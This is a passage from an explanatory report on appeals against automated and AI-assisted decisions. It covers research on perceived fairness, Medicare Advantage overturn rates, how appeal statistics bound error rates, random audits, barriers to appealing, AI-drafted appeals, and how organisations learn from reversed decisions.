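Research on loans supports the finding that people want an appeal, but the evidence on human involvement is less clear. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, an imaginary person whose loan application a bank had refused. Versions of the story differed in whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Depending on the version, Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again on the same information.

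Both kinds of appeal made the process seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. Explanations made people think that the bank had informed Kim more fairly. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about seven to one. The type of loan made no detectable difference to these results.

The results probably differ from those of the hiring experiment because the bank employee checked only doubtful cases, while the recruiter made the final decision. In their written comments, 75 participants in the loan study still asked for more human involvement. But 47 praised the speed of a process without it, which let Kim look for a loan elsewhere sooner.

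The appeals did less to make people feel heard. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's opportunity to express an opinion at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could send new information, and −0.65 if another person would make a new decision. They rated Kim's influence over the result below −1 in every version. These ratings suggest that people can approve of an appeal while doubting that it gives them much say.

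In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision to refuse them a loan. The options differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, but the form and speed of the review mattered more to them than who did it. When they explained what made a review fair, they mentioned dignity and being properly understood, but also the likelihood of a better result, so the same person may want an appeal for both reasons.

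An appeal does not always improve people's opinion of a decision. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on content moderation by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, in which participants imagined that Facebook had suspended their account. None of the appeal designs made the process seem fairer. Participants' existing opinion of Facebook may have outweighed the wording of an appeal form, whereas nobody had any past experience with Kim's bank.

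### When unfairness does not drive people away

The studies of hiring and loans described so far asked for opinions or imaginary choices. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, measured something closer to behaviour. In three experiments with a total of 1,497 participants, each person played a small-business owner seeking loans from a bank that used an AI model. They started with 600 coins, paid 50 to apply and received 100 if the bank approved the loan. After the first application, they could stop or apply up to nine more times. Before each one, they could pay 5 coins to try to raise their credit score, which worked 44% of the time in the first experiment.

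Each application cost 50 coins and earned 100 if approved, so applying was profitable on average only if the chance of approval was above 50%. The fair model approved 15% of people with the lowest scores and 7 percentage points more at each higher score level, so applications became profitable at scores above 600. The biased model approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other at every level. Participants could see how it had treated both groups.

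People in the disadvantaged group rated the biased model as less fair, but they did not apply less or invest less in their credit scores. The result was the same when the researchers divided participants by gender instead of assigning them to a red or blue group. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants had no way to improve their scores, and those the system disadvantaged were less willing to stay. Hope of doing better next time may therefore keep people applying to a system they think is unfair.

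Neither version of the bank offered an appeal, so the experiments do not show what one would have added. They do weaken a common argument for appeals, which is that people will leave if they think a system is unfair. Lenders that advise refused applicants on how to qualify may keep them coming back without treating them any more fairly.

### Grievances and quitting at work

Research on trade unions has tracked actual resignations for decades. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied Hirschman's theory to American workplaces and found that union members were less likely to quit than similar non-union workers, even at the same pay. They attributed this largely to voice, because a union gives workers a way to fix problems without leaving.

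However, unions also negotiate holidays, pensions and rules that reward long service, any of which might persuade someone to stay. In *Grievance Procedure Strength and Teacher Quits*, Rees (1991) better separated the effect of grievance procedures from these other influences by comparing teachers whose union contracts contained stronger or weaker procedures. Teachers with the strongest procedures were less likely to quit.

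Procedures that the employer runs alone seem to do less to keep people in their jobs. Batt, Colvin and Keefe (2002), in *Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates*, used a 1998 survey of workplaces in the American telecommunications industry. They found lower quit rates, after controlling for pay and other employment practices, in workplaces with a union and in those where employees joined problem-solving groups or self-directed teams. Non-union procedures for resolving disputes had no significant association with quitting. Workplaces that monitored employees electronically had higher quit rates, which is a concern for employers that combine close automated monitoring with an appeals inbox.

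Appeals against AI decisions usually resemble the non-union procedures, in that the employer writes the rules, chooses the reviewer and can change either. A survey of workplaces at one point in time cannot prove that unions caused people to stay, but it gives employers little reason to expect an internal appeal to have the same effect.

Workers who use a grievance procedure may fare worse than those who don't. David Lewin and Richard Peterson studied steelworks, department stores, hospitals and public schools for *The Modern Grievance Procedure in the United States* (1988). Before the disputes, employees who went on to file grievances had much the same performance ratings and promotion rates as their colleagues. After the employer and the union settled the grievances, these employees received lower ratings and fewer promotions, and more of them left.

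One explanation is retaliation. *Managerial Reactions to Employee Dissent* (Klaas and DeNisi, 1989) found that supervisors gave lower ratings to employees who had filed grievances against them, particularly when the employee had won. Another is that the dispute itself made people unhappy enough to perform worse or leave. Either way, a procedure can make a workplace more attractive to most employees while the few who use it suffer.

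Loyal employees may not complain. Boroff and Lewin (1997), in *Loyalty, Voice, and Intent to Exit a Union Firm*, surveyed employees who believed that their company had treated them unfairly. The more loyal ones were less likely to file a grievance, and those who did file were more likely to be thinking of leaving. The loyal employees seem to have put up with the problem, whereas Hirschman had expected loyalty to encourage people to voice complaints. An employer that receives few complaints may therefore be hearing least from its most loyal employees.

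People might feel safer complaining about software than about a manager, because software can't take offence. *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues, reports three scenario experiments in which people were more willing to make suggestions to an algorithm managing their work than to a human boss. The difference disappeared for tasks that involved emotions. In a real company, however, a complaint about a productivity score may go to the manager who bought the software or relied on the score to discipline someone. People who appeal need at least as much protection from punishment as Colorado's draft rules on human review gave the reviewer.

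### Behaviour towards automated systems

Field studies give a mixed picture of how people respond to automation when the outcome matters to them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment company assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and some to an AI, and let others choose. Of those with a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also more likely to start the job and still be in it a month later.

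These applicants behaved very differently from what surveys about AI in hiring would suggest. But they were accepting only an automated interviewer, because human recruiters still made all the hiring decisions. That fits the American job seekers' strong preference for having a person decide. It also suggests that applicants may tolerate a good deal of automation if a human makes the final decision.

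Automated rejection seems to have driven volunteers away from Wikipedia. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) investigated why the number of active editors had fallen since 2007. Experienced editors had begun using software to find and undo bad edits quickly. This kept out vandals, but it also removed the work of many well-meaning newcomers, who were then less likely to stay. Volunteers can leave easily, so Wikipedia is closer than most workplaces to the situation Hirschman described, in which an organisation loses people before it learns what they objected to.

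*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), a study of 32 million Reddit posts, found that users who received an explanation after moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as explanations from people. For this kind of engagement, in which users learn and follow the rules, a clear reason may matter more than who gives it.

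None of these three studies compares people who could appeal with people who could not. A deployer could run that comparison by introducing appeals in some regions before others, then counting how many refused customers or applicants in each return within a year. The count should include people who never appealed, because having the option may also affect whether they return.

### Appeals that lead nowhere

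One objection is that an ignored appeal does more harm than no appeal at all. *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues, 1979) found that people who had a say but still got a poor result, and then learned that somebody else also thought it unfair, were more dissatisfied than people who had never had a say. A suspended driver can easily find others online with the same story, so a platform that rejects every appeal with the same message should expect this reaction.

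Customers respond similarly when a company handles a problem badly. *The Service Encounter* (Bitner, Booms and Tetreault, 1990) collected 699 accounts of good and bad experiences with airlines, hotels and restaurants. About 43% of the bad ones concerned how staff had responded after something went wrong. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) combined earlier studies and found that customers could be more satisfied after an excellent response than if nothing had gone wrong, but were not reliably more willing to buy again.

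The students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study nevertheless preferred speaking too late to affect the decision to not speaking at all. The belief that someone listened seems to be what matters. People may accept losing if they receive a specific answer to their evidence, but an automatic reply a minute after they upload twelve documents shows that nobody read them. A deployer that lacks the resources to review appeals properly would do better to say so and direct people to an outside body than to collect evidence it will ignore.

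The opposite objection is more troubling because it applies to appeals that leave people satisfied. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reports that outcomes mostly determine how satisfied people are with a decision, while the process has more influence on their opinion of the institution that made it. *High procedural fairness* explains, in its summary of earlier research, that when employees think a process is fair, their support for a decision and for the organisation depends less on whether they got what they wanted. An organisation could exploit this by offering a courteous appeal that almost never changes the decision. A qualified applicant who loses such an appeal may blame themselves and stop looking for the error.

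*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the purpose of contesting a decision as "a credible second look". The aim is to make an organisation answer for its decisions, whether or not people end up agreeing with them. On this view, an appeal process has to show people how to challenge a decision, reconsider it promptly and impartially, and provide an explanation and remedy that make sense by the organisation's own published standards. A process that never corrects a mistake fails this test, even if it is courteous and everyone who uses it is satisfied.

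This is a good standard, but the people affected often cannot tell whether an appeal meets it. The job seekers in the hiring experiment preferred a system that offered a re-review, even though they knew only that it was available. An employer could therefore gain much of the goodwill by announcing an appeal and then save money by neglecting it, at least until rejected applicants compared their experiences. This would be harder to do if the employer had to publish how long its reviews take and let an outsider read a sample of them.

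## Who appeals, and what overturn rates show about errors

An organisation that handles appeals can easily calculate its *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes. This rate does not measure how often the organisation makes errors overall, because it leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. American health insurers publish some of the largest figures, which are much weaker evidence of error than they seem.

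### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nearly all its members need the insurer's permission, called prior authorization, for some expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. In 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The insurers did not have to publish how many denials people appealed.

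KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. That makes about 380,000 reversals from 470,000 appeals, while about 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them. The overturn rate for 2025 is lower, but it covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't prove that anything changed.

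None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from the rest. Insurers do use AI to review requests, and KFF thinks such technology partly explains why the median response time is only about a day.

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay. RISE's *OIG puts new numbers on Medicare Advantage prior authorization* reports that insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility and reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for requests that insurers decided themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials, according to the hospital association AHA. An advocacy group for Medicare Advantage told MedCity News (2026) that the data came from 2024 and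 that insurers had since stopped requiring about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their markets. This change spares many patients a wait but does not explain why insurers reversed so many of the 2024 denials on appeal.

NaviHealth also had a program, nH Predict, that estimated how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that the program had a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the program was a guide and did not decide coverage. Even if both figures were right, they would show that about 0.2% of the denials were wrong, but not how many of the unappealed denials were.

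### Ten thousand rejections

A reversal does not always mean the original decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document the insurer needed, in which case the denial may have been correct on the evidence available. People who appeal may also have unusually strong cases.

Suppose a deployer rejects 1,000 applicants who met its standard and 9,000 who did not. Some people in both groups appeal. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful rejections they see and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

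| | Rejections | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 1,000 | 300 | 240 |
| Rightly rejected | 9,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 250 |

The overturn rate is 50%, but only 10% of the rejections were wrong. Appeals reversed 2.5% of all rejections, so a deployer that used that figure as its error rate would underestimate its errors by three-quarters. Of the 1,000 people it wrongly rejected, 760 remain rejected, because 700 never appealed and 60 lost their appeals.

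The general formula has five unknowns. Write e for the share of rejections that are wrong, a₁ for the share of wrongly rejected people who appeal, and s₁ for the share of their appeals that succeed. For rightly rejected people, the corresponding shares are a₂ and s₂. Then:

overturn rate = [e × a₁ × s₁ + (1 − e) × a₂ × s₂] / [e × a₁ + (1 − e) × a₂]

In the example this is (0.024 + 0.001) / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.5. The deployer knows the result and the total number of appeals, but it cannot calculate e from them. Its records would be the same if 5,000 of the rejections were wrong and people appealed less often, with 300 appeals from the wrongly rejected and 200 from the others.

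The overturn rate also depends on the reviewers. If they reversed only 10% of the wrongful rejections they saw, 40 of the 500 appeals would succeed. The deployer could then present its 8% overturn rate as a good result, although its original decisions were just as bad and its reviewers corrected fewer of the errors.

Comparing overturn rates between organisations is risky. In 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. The higher overturn rate may therefore partly reflect better review.

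Overturn rates also depend on the legal test. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) reports that parents in England won 9.7% of appeals over infant-class places in 2024/25, compared with 28.3% for other primary classes. The law limits infant classes to 30 pupils per teacher and makes exceptions hard to win.

### The range of possible error rates

Suppose now that the reviewers never make a mistake. The 250 successful appellants were then wrongly rejected and the 250 unsuccessful ones rightly rejected, but the other 9,500 people could all belong to either group. If nothing is known about them, the error rate could be anything from 2.5% to 97.5%. With A for the share of rejections that people appeal and R for the overturn rate, the bounds are:

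A × R ≤ error rate ≤ A × R + (1 − A)

The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of worst-case reasoning in work such as *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). The distance between the bounds is 1 − A, the share of people who did not appeal, so a change in the overturn rate shifts the range without narrowing it. If every full or partial reversal corrected an error, the error rate for the 2024 Medicare Advantage denials was between 9.3% and 97.8%. If the reviewers' accuracy is also unknown, even these limits no longer hold.

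A deployer can narrow the range by assuming that wrongly rejected people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly rejected ones. Errors are then at least as common among appellants as among other rejected people, so the error rate cannot exceed the overturn rate. In the example, this lowers the upper limit from 97.5% to 50%. The assumption can fail when the cause of an error also stops the person from appealing.

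### What a random audit adds

The deployer could learn much more by picking 400 of the 10,000 rejections at random and having experts decide them again. If the experts judged correctly, they would find about 40 errors. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.029

The audit would therefore usually estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, with fewer reviews than the 500 appeals required. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recommends the same approach for government agencies that decide large numbers of routine cases. It treats such an agency as a statistical system whose error and bias rates can be estimated from samples and appeals.

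*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes an audit by the HHS inspector general of a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked every case file, and doctors read the medical records in some cases. The inspector general found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

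Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that year, but people appealed only 7.5% of all denials. In the audit, insurers had reversed about 3% of the prior authorization denials, according to Advisory Board (2022). As in the invented example, the estimated error rate was far below the overturn rate and far above the share of all denials that were reversed.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they were no more accurate than the reviewers in the example, they would spot 80% of the wrongful rejections and wrongly flag 5% of the correct ones, so they would report an error rate of 12.5% instead of the true 10%. The deployer could correct for this by calculating (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%, but it would first have to measure the auditors' accuracy on cases with known answers.

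Like reviewers, auditors who see only the deployer's file can repeat the errors in it, so they need to contact at least some of the people in the sample and ask them for evidence. They also need larger samples to compare groups. If only 40 of the 400 people belong to an ethnic minority, the margin of error for that group is about 9 percentage points, too wide to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%.

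### Wrongful approvals

Wrongful approvals almost never reach an appeal unless somebody other than the recipient can challenge them, as people who report a post can under the EU's Digital Services Act. A borrower who gets a loan they can't afford has no reason to appeal, at least until the payments become a problem. Nor does a job applicant who gets an interview because a program misread their CV. If a deployer judged its system only by appeals, a system that approved everyone would appear to make no errors.

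Records of what happens after a decision have the opposite gap, since a lender learns only whether the people it approves repay. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap, in which the decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a known outcome. The paper discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. In lending, defaults reveal some wrongful approvals and appeals reveal some wrongful rejections, but neither record covers people who are refused and don't appeal.

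This also limits audits. An expert can check whether a treatment met Medicare's written rules, but can only guess whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences between decision-makers to help with this problem. If cases reach judges roughly at random, the most lenient judge releases some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the outcomes for those people help to show what the stricter judges got wrong.

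A single automated cut-off produces no such differences, so a deployer would have to create some by approving a few randomly chosen people below it. This would cost an employer little if approval meant only an interview. It would cost a lender more, and it would be indefensible if a wrongful approval could get someone hurt.

### Why people do not appeal

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) examined how people challenge decisions about land near Chennai, India, and about housing near Boston. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions. The researchers interviewed applicants, officials, and the lawyers and charity workers who help people apply. Applicants near Chennai belonged to the Irula, an Indigenous community, and wanted deeds to land on which they could build homes. Those near Boston wanted public housing or help with rent.

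Many obstacles were unrelated to the strength of a case. Irula applicants lost a day's pay whenever they travelled to a government office. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone because, unlike educated people, they could not "speak well or courageously". Residents of one village said that a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. They were more willing to complain as a group, and charity workers from their own community organised joint letters and protests.

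An immigrant from El Salvador who lived near Boston did not want to appeal when the housing authority refused her priority status, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to cause trouble. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal, and she won. She still did not understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she would not appeal again. The appeal records alone would show that she won, but not that she almost didn't appeal.

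Missed letters make appeal statistics harder to interpret because they can undermine the assumption that wronged people appeal more often. The Boston-area authorities generally gave people 10 days to answer a letter and removed those who didn't reply from the waiting list. One woman who had followed up on her application for about a decade found out on a visit that she had been removed, and staff told her to apply again. Someone who has moved to a shelter may miss both the request for information and the later letter explaining how to appeal. People removed this way can still qualify for housing, but they are less likely to appeal than people who were correctly refused and got their letters.

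Others look for a way around the decision. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how people on Reddit discussed Canadian visitor visas in *Is This Not Enough?*. Canada uses software to sort these applications by complexity and to confirm that some straightforward applicants are eligible. Officers make every refusal and don't see the software's analysis. The researchers collected about 3,200 posts on Canadian immigration, roughly 5% of which were on topics specific to these visas.

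Refused applicants usually tried to work out what had been missing instead of arguing that the officer was wrong. One poster's friend had been refused a transit visa partly for lack of money, despite reporting C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. The poster asked whether that was too little. Others suggested sending proof of property or a letter from an employer. A pregnant woman who wanted her parents' help had reapplied for them after one refusal, and worried that a second refusal would hurt their chances.

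The study did not measure how many people appealed, and people who post on Reddit may differ from other applicants. But it points to a gap in appeal statistics, which leave out wrongly refused people who apply again instead of appealing. A deployer could look for second applications that succeed although the applicant's circumstances have barely changed, since at least one of the two decisions is then probably wrong. Appeal statistics also miss the software's own mistakes, because it can only decide in an applicant's favour and no applicant will appeal against a favourable decision.

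### Certain wins and hopeless appeals

Some people do not appeal for reasons other than fear, cost or lost letters. Cerrone and colleagues removed most such obstacles in a laboratory experiment with 1,022 participants. In each round, seven people competed for six places at three schools. They ranked the schools, and a program allocated the places. In some versions, they could then appeal to any school they had ranked above the one they got. Appealing was free but required a short typing task.

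Each school had rules about which children took priority. One allocation method, immediate acceptance, permanently gave places to those who had ranked a school first, even if somebody who had ranked it second had higher priority. Under the strict appeal rule, an appeal was certain to succeed if the person making it had higher priority, and certain to fail otherwise. Participants knew the schools' priorities and everyone's preferences, but not the rankings others had submitted.

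Participants filed 166 of the 233 appeals that were certain to improve their result, along with 465 that could not succeed. The success rate was therefore 26%, which does not account for the 67 certain wins that nobody filed. Under another method, deferred acceptance, the program never broke the priority rules, so no appeal could succeed under the strict rule. Participants still filed 1,083 of the 1,845 appeals open to them.

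Disappointment predicted appeals better than the strength of the claim did. People left without a school place were 51 percentage points more likely to appeal than people who got their true first choice. A claim that was certain to succeed raised the chance of appealing a particular rejection by only 7 points. If real appellants behave similarly, deployers cannot rely on people with good cases to appeal.

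The option to appeal also helped people before anyone used it. Under immediate acceptance, ranking a popular school first is risky, because a child who fails to get in may find the second choice already full. With strict appeals available, the share of participants who ranked the schools in their true order of preference rose from 28% to 39%, although one of the two statistical tests did not confirm this increase. Cerrone and colleagues calculate that about 60% of the improvement in people's placements was already present before any appeal was decided. An overturn rate does not measure this benefit. An employer that abolished appeals because few succeeded might get fewer applicants with unusual careers.

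However, successful appeals in the experiment created extra places, as they do in English schools. An employer with one vacancy cannot do the same. Parents in England lodged about 52,000 appeals for 2024/25 and won nearly one in five of those heard. Real families also differ in ways that the participants did not. Earlier research that the paper cites found that appeals were more common in affluent areas and that disadvantaged and minority pupils were less likely to get into a preferred school through an appeal.

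### AI tools that draft appeals

A language model can turn a refusal letter and a few documents into an appeal within minutes. Caputo argues that such tools could also identify missing evidence and deadlines, which would help people who cannot afford a lawyer. He would let government agencies provide them, but warns that an agency's system might explain a refusal in a way designed to discourage appeals. A tool from a legal-aid group would not have that conflict of interest.

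A language model can give much of the kind of help that lawyers gave near Boston. Tenants facing eviction from public housing often just apologised and promised that the problem would not happen again. A lawyer would explain that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and that a doctor would review the medication, which gave the authority a reason to change its mind. Applicants also did better if they knew legal terms such as "reasonable accommodation", even though the law did not require any particular words. But a model that invents a doctor's appointment to make a letter more persuasive could destroy the tenant's credibility.

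Some of the best evidence on whether these tools widen access comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes them on to banks and other companies. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024, with a slightly higher share in areas with lower levels of education. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin found in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* that consumers who used AI to write their complaints were more likely to get compensation or another remedy.

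These findings suggest that AI helps people who write badly or lack confidence. They do not show how many of those people would otherwise have stayed silent, and both studies had to infer AI use from the text.

Companies' own success rates are weaker evidence. In 2016 the founder of DoNotPay, a chatbot that drafted appeals against parking fines, said it had won 160,000 of 250,000 cases. That 64% overturn rate does not show how many of the drivers would have won by writing their own letters. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

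Easier filing could also overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose AI tools increase appeals in the invented example from 300 to 600 among wrongly rejected people and from 200 to 1,400 among rightly rejected people. If the reviewers stay as accurate as before, they reverse 480 wrongful rejections and 70 correct ones. Twice as many wrongly rejected people win, but the overturn rate falls from 50% to 27.5%, which a manager could mistake for a sign of a wave of frivolous appeals.

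But the reviewers now have four times as many cases. If the deployer hires no more reviewers and the heavier workload halves the share of wrongful rejections they catch, from 80% to 40%, they correct 240, as many as before the tools arrived. Volunteers who maintain free software have faced a similar overload. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist had taken up too much of their time.

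Caputo worries about AI-written comments flooding public consultations on new regulations, and suggests checking that commenters are real people and grouping near-identical submissions. Fake submissions are less of a threat to appeals, because each one has to match a decision about a particular person. The more likely problem is thousands of real people sending long, fluent letters in which the important fact is hard to find. A deployer could ask appellants to identify the entry they dispute and attach their evidence separately, so that a reviewer can check a bank statement without first reading the whole letter. This is preferable to charging a fee, which would deter poorer people.

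## How upheld appeals change the system

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the fault that caused it will keep producing similar errors until someone fixes it. The reviewer who grants the appeal rarely has the authority to fix the fault.

Suppose a delivery app suspends a courier for missing three deliveries. The courier appeals and sends photographs of the parcels on the customers' doorsteps. The reviewer finds that the app recorded the parcels as undelivered because the courier's phone lost its location signal in an underground car park. The reviewer restores the account, but other couriers who deliver to the same building could still be suspended for the same reason.

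### From one reversal to a repair

To trace the fault, the company needs a record of the model version, the data it received, the cut-off in force and the reviewer's reason for the reversal. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) adds that the record should cover relevant circumstances outside the system. Its example is Lufthansa's pricing software, which raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper seats had already gone and prices within each class were in line with earlier years. Checking this required knowing which seats were on sale at the time.

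The version of the model that made the decision matters because a newer one may decide the same case differently, and because the organisation may be wrong about which version it is running. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the state's software vendor had mistakenly used a version that did not account for diabetes.

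Next, the reviewer should classify the cause of the reversal so that the company can count similar cases. "Location data wrong: no signal" works for this purpose, while "courier sent photographs" only describes the evidence. Some reversals do not indicate a fault in the system, because the person supplied a fact that nobody could have expected it to have. The company should count these too, and if many people supply the same fact on appeal, it should ask for that fact before deciding.

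Staff can then search for everyone affected by the same fault. Suppose they find that 200 couriers were suspended based on a delivery with no signal, and only 40 of them appealed. The company should reopen the other 160 cases without waiting for appeals. It can restore accounts where its records already show the courier did nothing wrong, ask the remaining couriers for evidence, and pay those it wronged for the work they lost.

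The change should address the cause of the error, so retraining the model makes sense only if the model caused it. The company could change the data source by asking for a photograph whenever the signal drops, or change the rule so that deliveries without a signal don't count as missed. Raising the threshold from three missed deliveries to five would be easier, but a thief could take two more parcels before being suspended, and an honest courier who visits the car park every day would still be suspended.

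Finally, the company should test the repair on randomly chosen cases, since almost any repair will look good on the appeals that prompted it. Suppose it runs the old and new versions on 2,000 past cases, including couriers whom the app never suspended, and the versions disagree about 30 of them. Experts who don't know which version gave which answer side with the new one 24 times and the old one 6 times. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 1 in 700 such tests.

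The experts can ignore the other 1,970 cases when comparing the versions, because in each one both versions are right or both are wrong. They should look closely at the six cases that got worse, some of which may involve couriers who switched off their location on purpose. Only an ordinary random audit will find errors that both versions share.

### Repairs to a vendor's system

When a vendor built the model, the deployer receives the appeals but does not have the code. The deployer should keep the record, classify the causes, find the other people affected and correct their decisions, because it made those decisions and knows whom to contact. The vendor should log every version, repair the code and warn its other customers, who may have the same fault. The deployer should then run its own test of the repair instead of relying on the vendor's assurance.

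The contract needs to set a deadline for repairs and let the deployer return to an earlier version or switch the system off. It also helps if one of the deployer's employees is responsible for tracking each fault until it is fixed. Otherwise, the appeals team may assume that the vendor knows about the fault, while the vendor assumes there isn't one because it has received no complaints.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) identified this kind of gap in an unnamed Dutch city. The city publishes an algorithm register, a list of the algorithms it uses and what they do. One entry describes Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. An outside contractor, Bizzomate, developed it.

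The researchers used a method from safety engineering that starts with a harm, such as wrongly denying benefits, and works out which missing or mistaken actions could lead to it. Eight people took part: four city employees, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. Six of them annotated maps of who controls the system and who reports to whom, and added parts that were missing from the register.

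Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. The register mentions, but does not publish, the city's assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. According to that assessment, nobody tracked error metrics, and errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Avola also sends incident reports to Bizzomate, but one participant could not tell whether these covered wrong decisions or only technical faults.

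De Troya and colleagues therefore listed "failure to learn from aggregated complaints" as a hazard. If each caseworker settles complaints separately, a pattern may go unnoticed, so nobody asks the developer to correct the program. The researchers inferred this danger from documents and discussions rather than observing it, and they did not interview the developers, who may test the program more thoroughly than the city's paperwork suggests. Still, the city has no good basis for calling errors marginal if it doesn't count them.

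### Correcting an error or questioning the rule

*Organizational Learning* (1978), by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, distinguishes two ways of learning from mistakes. In *single-loop learning*, an organisation corrects an error but keeps its existing goals and rules. In *double-loop learning*, it also questions those goals and rules. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below a set temperature, while double-loop learning would involve asking whether the set temperature is right.

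Argyris and Schön thought that organisations find it much harder to question their rules (double-loop learning) than to correct errors within them (single-loop learning), partly because people avoid questions that might embarrass them or their superiors. A manager can correct a courier's location data without admitting to a bad decision, but someone who asks whether the app should suspend people automatically may be criticising the executive who approved it.

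The cause of a reversal suggests which kind of learning the organisation needs, and therefore who should approve the repair.

| Cause of the reversal | Likely repair | Kind of learning | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Correct the record and check where it came from | Single-loop | The manager responsible for the data |
| Misapplied rule | Fix the code or the instructions to staff | Single-loop | The manager responsible for the system |
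| Unusual circumstances | Make an exception; if they recur, add them to the rule | Single-loop for one exception, double-loop for a new rule | The reviewer for one exception, a senior manager for a new rule |
| Bad rule | Change or abandon the rule | Double-loop | Senior managers, after consulting people it affects |
| No authority to use the system | Stop using it and get independent legal advice | Double-loop | The head of the organisation |

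One reversal may be enough to justify a double-loop review, because a well-reasoned ruling that a practice is illegal could apply to everyone. Repeated cases, such as forty couriers with missing signals, reveal a pattern, but an organisation that waits for a certain number of successful appeals could miss the most serious faults.

Automatic retraining is almost always single-loop, meaning that it can make a model better at predicting its target but cannot correct a badly chosen target. For example, the American health-care algorithm used past costs to estimate patients' needs. It could have become better at predicting costs and still recommended too little help for Black patients.

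### How robodebt survived the tribunal

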